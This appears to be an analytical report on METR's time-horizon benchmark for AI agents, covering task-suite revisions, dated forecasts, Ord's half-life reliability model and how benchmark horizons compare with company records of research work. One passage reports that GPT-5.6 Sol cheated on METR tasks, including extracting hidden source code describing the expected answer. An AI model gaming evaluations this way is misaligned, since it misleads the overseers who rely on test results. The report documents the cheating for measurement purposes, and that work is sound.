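| Model | TH1 (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5, the horizon grew 26-fold on TH1 and 61-fold on TH1.1. About half of the difference comes from GPT-4's lower result on TH1.1 and half from GPT-5's higher one.

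METR attributes most of the overall change to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It says the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. METR also changed its testing software, but this mattered less. On the old tasks, the new software raised the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 to 164 minutes and lowered that of o3 from 94 to 78.

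The larger suite made recent results more precise. The top of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate on TH1 to 2.3 times on TH1.1. TH1 had especially few tasks at the lengths that separated the leading models of 2025. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) counted only 14 between one and four hours, so a company that happened to train its models on similar problems could have improved its results considerably.

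The choice of tasks can't explain the whole speedup, since even on TH1, horizons have doubled every 109 days since 2024, little more than half the long-run doubling time. TH1.1 overlaps too heavily with TH1 to confirm this faster trend, although *METR Time Horizons* took it as confirmation. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a re-analysis of METR's individual test runs, counts 155 shared tasks and 1,707 shared runs, and warns against treating the two releases as independent replications.

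A single change of pace around 2024 fits the measured doubling times better than continuous acceleration, although the newest figure comes from a different set of tasks. TH1.1's doubling time falls from 197 days to 131 and then to 89 as the starting year moves later, which might suggest that growth is still accelerating. But the newest figure, from Kinniment and colleagues, is about 3.6 months (110 days). If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, six more doublings would have cut 89 days to about 47.

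### Long tasks without human times

The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only a few of them. In his January note, Kwa passed on his colleague Tom Cunningham's concern that systematic errors in METR's estimates for long tasks could lead it to misjudge how much growth accelerated in 2025. Kwa was less worried about the long-run trend, because task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error that grew with length would change the slope only a little.

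*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, an early check by someone who had built tasks for METR, reproduced the original results and then left out every task with an estimated time. The trend barely changed. With or without those tasks, it led to month-long horizons before 2030, or by 2028 using only models since GPT-4o. The contributor suggested that METR might be good at estimating, or that most of the estimated tasks were so hard that no AI had ever completed them. If the second explanation is right, the check is only weak evidence about the current trend, because agents now complete such tasks. According to Cotra, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

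ErnestScribbler's robustness check covers more kinds of error, including errors in METR's estimated times. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14% but barely changed the doubling time.

ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, whose speed would make those tasks look shorter than if the people who did the easier tasks had done them. Suppose that the people who did the eight-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those who did the four-minute ones. The slower group would have needed 16 hours for the eight-hour tasks. Progress from the four-minute tasks to the eight-hour ones would then amount to 7.9 doublings instead of 6.9, so the true doubling time would be about 13% shorter than the measured one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

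If METR's estimates for long tasks are too high, the error goes the other way, but it would have to be large to explain the recent speedup. Starting from GPT-5's 137 minutes in August 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives a horizon of about 10 hours in November 2026. Starting from the 214 minutes that METR measured for GPT-5 on TH1.1, it gives about 16 hours. Kinniment and colleagues found a horizon of about one 40-hour week. For the old trend to have continued, METR would have had to overestimate week-long tasks by a factor of 2.5 to 4 relative to shorter ones. That is possible for work that few people have done from start to finish, but it is a larger error than ordinary differences between workers would suggest.

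### Equal multiples and unequal steps

Even if task lengths were measured perfectly, it would be unclear how much harder a task becomes for an AI when its length doubles. METR assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount with every doubling of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve, shared by all the AIs, that converts a task's human time into difficulty. On groups of tasks left out of the fitting, their estimates predicted results better than a slightly improved version of METR's method on all 12 of the scores they used.

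The curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is flat and a small improvement can raise a model's time horizon by several doublings. The estimates changed most for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these estimates moved outside METR's own confidence intervals. The methods gave nearly the same estimates for the strongest AIs.

This affects the evidence for acceleration, because GPT-4 is in the flat range. Any trend that begins in 2023 starts from GPT-4's horizon, which also fell the most when METR changed the tasks. A forecaster estimating how fast horizons are growing now should put more weight on models with horizons above 30 minutes.

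But the flat range probably didn't create the acceleration. Nguyen and Fithian also gave each AI an ability score that they did not convert into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons for leading models almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own horizons did. METR's graph seems to track ability on its tasks very well, even where it converts ability into minutes badly, so the faster growth since 2024 should appear in the ability scores too.

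The task-length trend would be superexponential if each doubling were easier than the last. METR's data show no sign of this, since doublings get harder once a model leaves the flat range. The straight part of the curve may not continue, however. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could become flat or steep again for tasks longer than a day. A flat stretch there would look like a sudden acceleration on METR's graph even if AI ability were growing at its usual rate.

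Their criticism doesn't extend to the exponential trend itself. The trend also doesn't depend on the S-shaped curve that METR fits to each model's results. A commenter replying to *How to game the METR plot* points out that many other curves fit about as well and still produce an exponential trend.

### How dated forecasts have done

Several forecasters have published predictions that later measurements can test. Where a forecaster gave only a doubling time, the table applies it to GPT-5's horizon.

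| Forecast | Predicted horizon | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* graph, April 2025 | 4 hours at 80% by the end of 2025 | About 3 hours in September 2026 |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | About 15 hours at 50% by November 2026 | About 40 hours |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | About 2 hours at 80% by September 2026 | About 3 hours |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours at 50% by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November |
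| Cotra, March 2026 | More than 100 hours at 50% by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November |

Lifland and Kokotajlo later disowned the graph from *AI 2027*. In August 2025, a commenter on tdo's post had already argued, correctly, that GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes was strong evidence against it, since a model would have needed a horizon almost ten times as long by the end of the year to match the graph.

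Greenblatt made the opposite mistake and forecast growth that was too slow. Greenblatt thought a one-time jump with the release of o3 might explain the fast growth of 2025, and expected doublings of around 170 days for the next two years. At that rate, AI would succeed at two-week tasks half of the time around the start of 2028. The 50% horizon is well ahead of this forecast, though the 80% horizon has stayed fairly close to it. Greenblatt also lowered an estimate of the chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, from 25% to 15%.

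Cotra's January forecast had a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In March, Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours. By then, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached half of the median predicted in January, with ten months of the year left, and agents had completed some very precisely specified projects that would take people weeks or months.

METR's November result supports raising Cotra's January median, but not as far as the revised guess. A horizon of 40 hours that doubles every 3.6 months would reach about 50 hours at the end of December. This is just above Cotra's original 80th percentile and about half of the revised guess. The comparison is inexact because Cotra was forecasting performance on tasks like those in the earlier suite, and some of the new tasks are more open-ended. In March, Cotra had also doubted that METR could make enough long tasks of the old kind to measure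 horizons through the end of the year.

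## Whether task lengths on benchmarks carry over to real work

Forecasts that AI agents will soon complete month-long tasks refer to the kind of task METR uses in its tests. A company that wants to employ an agent needs to know how it will do on the company's own work, where agents generally do worse than on test tasks of the same nominal length. Forecasters disagree about how much worse they do and whether the difference is growing.

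### How METR's tasks differ from jobs

METR makes its tasks self-contained and clearly specified, so that a person and an agent can start from the same instructions and a program can score the result. But METR points out that most jobs involve dealing with other people and that no program can score how well someone has done them. None of the tasks in its earlier suites required a conversation with a person, although people rarely work alone on a project that takes months.

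The test tasks also look longer than similar work inside a company because the people METR times are new to each task and lack an insider's context. If they were 5 to 18 times slower than insiders on long tasks, as newcomers were on METR's own software, a 40-hour task on METR's scale would take an experienced insider 2 to 8 hours.

Automatically graded tasks probably overstate how well models do on real work. AI companies can use reinforcement learning to train models on any task that a program can grade, so models get a lot of practice at such tasks. In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa concluded that writing gradable tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance would essentially mean building more realistic training environments than the AI companies have. He also mentioned a possible selection bias, because METR mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in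 a year or two.

A scoring program may also accept work that the person who set the task would reject. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run in its standard agent setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting the cheating runs as successes gave more than 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

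Kwa and colleagues at METR tested how much realism matters by rating the longer tasks in the original suite on 16 features of messy work, such as limited resources and the need to coordinate in real time. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on the cleaner ones.

Grading by people made a larger difference. In 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two open-source software projects. Its code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of the code METR reviewed was good enough to add to the project as it stood. Common problems included missing tests and poor code quality. A company could still save time by having an engineer fix such code, but it couldn't leave the whole job to the agent.

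When METR assessed the risks of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it treated its benchmark estimates as rough upper bounds on real-world ability, because agents had rarely done as well in real use.

### Horizons in other fields

The length of tasks that AI models can complete differs even more between fields than between clean and messy versions of software work. In July 2025, METR compared these lengths, called time horizons, on nine benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, computer use and driving. The horizons differed more than a hundredfold, and their doubling times ranged from 2.5 to 17 months, with a median near 4.

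The doubling time determines how long a low starting point delays a field. A field whose horizon is a hundredth of software's is 6.6 doublings behind. It would take a little over two years to reach software's present level if its horizon doubled every 4 months, but more than nine years if it doubled every 17. Forecasters therefore can't get a date for another field by adding a standard delay to the date for software.

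Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software in the comparison, while horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. In a note for METR, Kwa attributes the gap partly to poor perception. An agent that misreads buttons will fail at short tasks as well as long ones, so a short horizon here doesn't show that the agent has trouble with long chains of work. Better vision could also lengthen the horizon suddenly.

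In some kinds of work, task length may not predict success at all. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of freelance programming jobs, each listed with the price the client paid. The price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate. Kwa wrote that he still didn't know why. If success doesn't fall as tasks get longer, the curve METR fits is flat, and there is no length at which it crosses 50% success.

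### Tasks that require judgment

For their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that a program can't grade. Newsroom America reports that one task was to design new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored and found none useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The evaluation-design task is especially relevant to forecasts of automated AI research because a researcher has to decide what is worth measuring before writing any code. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports similar complaints from OpenAI researchers interviewed by the company, who criticized the research judgment of the agents they use daily. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for pretraining that model's successor,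 GPT-6.2 Astra.

Models seem to be improving at this kind of work. According to Newsroom America, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal, however, reports that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. Even if the more favorable account is right, forecasters can't calculate a doubling time from such ratings. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

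Judgment may improve more slowly than coding, because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer immediately, and the merits of a research direction may take months to become clear. If this kind of training produced much of the growth in horizons since 2024, work that can't be checked this way should have benefited less.

### Reliability and Ord's half-life model

Agents also need to be reliable. Kwa notes that some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) gives a simple way to estimate how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to reach such rates.

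Ord assumes that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of human work. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work and a 50% chance of finishing Tuesday's then has a 25% chance of finishing both. In general, if h is the agent's 50% horizon and t is the time a person needs:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Ord calls h the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay. Solving for the task length at which the agent succeeds with probability p gives:

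t = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is therefore the 50% horizon divided by about 3.1, and the 99% horizon is the 50% horizon divided by about 69. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of 13 hours and a 99% horizon of 35 minutes. With a seven-month doubling time, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about three and a half years after the 50% horizon does. With a 3.6-month doubling time, the lag is 22 months.

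GPT-5's results don't fit the model well. The model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but tdo gives 25, so the ratio is 5.5 instead of 3.1. The table compares Ord's model with the curve METR fits:

| Human time for the task | GPT-5, constant failure rate | GPT-5, METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.5% | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 74% | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
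| 8 hours | 9% | 26% |
| 40 hours | less than 0.001% | 9% |

On METR's curve, GPT-5 is less reliable on short tasks than Ord's model predicts and far more reliable on long ones. Ord suggests in a footnote that some tasks may be riskier per minute than others, which would make the average success rate over easy and hard tasks fall more slowly with length than the curve for any one task.

METR's results for individual tasks support this explanation, since GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on about two-thirds of the tasks near its 50% horizon. If each attempt had been an independent coin flip, the results of six attempts at the same task would all match only about 3% of the time. GPT-5's success therefore depended much more on the task than on luck. A company could learn which jobs an agent can do and give it only those, but when an agent fails at a job, running it again will often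 not help.

Part of the mismatch may come from METR's method. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so the 80% horizon is not a fully separate measurement. Kwa explains that if a model gets better at very hard tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which can lower the model's 80% horizon even though it does no worse on short tasks. Ord had tested the idea on earlier models by comparing curves visually, without a formal statistical comparison. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ratio was about 4 (59 minutes to 15), which he considered close enough given the noise.

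The success rates of METR's human contractors depart even further from a constant failure rate. The contractors succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded 0.4% of the time at 12 hours. (Ord gives 6.25%, which is the correct figure for 6 hours.) People may be better at recovering from their mistakes, which would give them an advantage on long projects that a 50% horizon doesn't measure. But the human curve also combines people of different skill, which would produce the same pattern.

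Ord's model puts GPT-5's 99% horizon, the length of task it completes with 99% reliability, at two minutes, about four times the figure from METR's curve. Nobody can check this estimate yet. Kwa calculates that checking it would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, and that if 2% of them were broken, METR would estimate even a perfect agent's 99% horizon as zero.

### Company records of research work

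Naam uses OpenAI and Google data on the tasks their employees give to agents to argue that the best-known forecasts greatly overstate what agents can do. He estimated METR-style horizons for the companies' models from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimated 80% horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario were 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

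Naam's widest comparison uses the best model from any company, for which he estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

For its September post *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them between January and July. It sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome. The tasks came from ordinary use, which makes them more realistic than METR's, but OpenAI did not time people doing the same tasks. It also counted people who build infrastructure or manage projects as researchers.

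In the six months before the September post, researchers had intervened at least once in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Kwa warns that labor may not fall in proportion to the number of interventions, since more capable agents will probably fail in more complicated ways.

In November, OpenAI published a follow-up under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI reports its estimates of how often agents finished a task without anyone stepping in:

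| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These averages don't show how much agents' success varies between types of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, also reports that agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference. An agent is far more likely to succeed at checking on a training run than at writing such code, though the two may take a person equally long.

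Naam's estimate for OpenAI is consistent with the success rates in the table, according to a rough calculation that assumes typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale. The natural log of the odds of success in October was −0.16 for the shorter group and −0.62 for the longer, a drop of 0.46 for one doubling of length. On a curve of METR's type, the 50% horizon is then about 2.2 hours. An 80% success rate requires tasks about an eighth as long, or about 16 minutes, which is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies. But the data cover only tasks of two to eight hours, so the 80% figure is an extrapolation.

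Google's safety and security report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) also suggests that agents can't yet do research by themselves, although it concerns the pace of research rather than the length of tasks. It found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

### Objections to Naam's comparison

Naam acknowledges three objections: the Epoch Capabilities Index may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some of the tasks may be impossible.

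His largest ratios depend heavily on the choice of index. He estimated the 26.7-hour horizon from index scores rather than measuring it. 80,000 Hours gives an 80% horizon of only about three hours for the same month. METR found a working-week horizon for recent models at 50% success, and dividing that by GPT-5's ratio of 5.5 gives another estimate of about seven hours.

| Basis for the benchmark horizon | 80% horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's 12 minutes | Multiple of Google's 9 minutes |
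|---|---|---|---|
| Naam's estimate for the best model | 26.7 hours | 133 | 177 |
| Working week divided by 5.5 | about 7 hours | about 36 | about 48 |
| 80,000 Hours | about 3 hours | 15 | 20 |

Ratios above 100 therefore look exaggerated. The ratios of 33 and 41 are plausible, and even the most favorable row leaves a large gap.

A lead by Anthropic could explain part of the larger ratios, which use the best model from any company, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's internal results with benchmark estimates for its own models. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) also doubts that the lead is large and thinks GPT-6.2 is not far behind Claude Opus 5.5. Grendel1209 points out that OpenAI's researchers had greatly increased their use of agents, while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly leveled off.

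Anthropic says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Agents could improve quickly by that measure and still often fail to finish four-hour tasks without help.

A stronger objection is that some real tasks are impossible. METR usually knows that a task can be done, because a person has done it. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a problem that has no solution, or to get a good result from an idea that doesn't work. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time, and its 80% horizon wouldn't measure its ability on the rest.

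Correcting OpenAI's October figures for impossible tasks would lengthen the agents' estimated horizons, but not enough to close the gap. If 20% of the tasks in both groups were impossible, success rates on the rest would be 58% and 44%. The same calculation as before would give a 50% horizon of about 4 hours instead of 2.2, and an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes instead of 16. For the 80% horizon to reach four and a half hours, half of the tasks would have to be impossible, which seems too many. Even then, the 50% horizon would be about 8 hours, compared with a working week on METR's tasks.

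### Level and growth rate

Companies' records differ from METR's benchmark mainly in how long the horizon is. The rough calculation from OpenAI's October figures puts the 50% horizon on employees' tasks at about one-eighteenth of a 40-hour week. ErnestScribbler allows a factor of 2.3 for errors in human working times, which is too small to explain an 18-fold gap.

Different units could explain much more of the gap. If OpenAI's time estimates are for a researcher who already knows the company's code, one hour on its scale could equal 5 to 18 hours for the newcomers METR pays. A factor of 18 would account for the whole gap at 50% success. The two sets of results would then be compatible, but an employer would still find the agent much less useful than a horizon of one working week suggests.

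OpenAI's figures also allow a rough comparison of growth rates. Repeating the calculation for March gives:

| OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, the horizon still grows fast, but more slowly than on METR's tasks, where it doubles every 3.6 months. The gap between the two would have widened by about half in seven months. At 80% success, OpenAI's horizon barely grew, which agrees with Naam's finding that it grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts implied.

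The 80% result is weaker evidence than it looks. Agents' odds of success rose by a factor of 3.6 on the longer tasks and 2.9 on the shorter ones. This difference flattened the fitted curve and held down the 80% horizon, an effect Kwa described for METR's own curve. Counting successes on tasks of 10 to 30 minutes would be a much better test.

Changes in what researchers delegate could bias either growth rate. OpenAI reported in its September post that researchers were giving agents higher-level and longer tasks. If the work within each group became harder, that would hide some of the improvement. But researchers may also have learned which tasks suit an agent, which would raise the success rate even if the models had not changed.

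Compute counts say nothing on this question, because they don't record how well a model does on either kind of task.

The gap shifts the forecast date for month-long tasks by about two years. If horizons on METR's tasks start at a working week and keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach a month around mid-2027. If the horizon for agents working without help at OpenAI is instead 2.2 hours in October 2026 and doubles every five months, the agents would complete half of week-long tasks in mid-2028 and half of month-long tasks in the spring of 2029.
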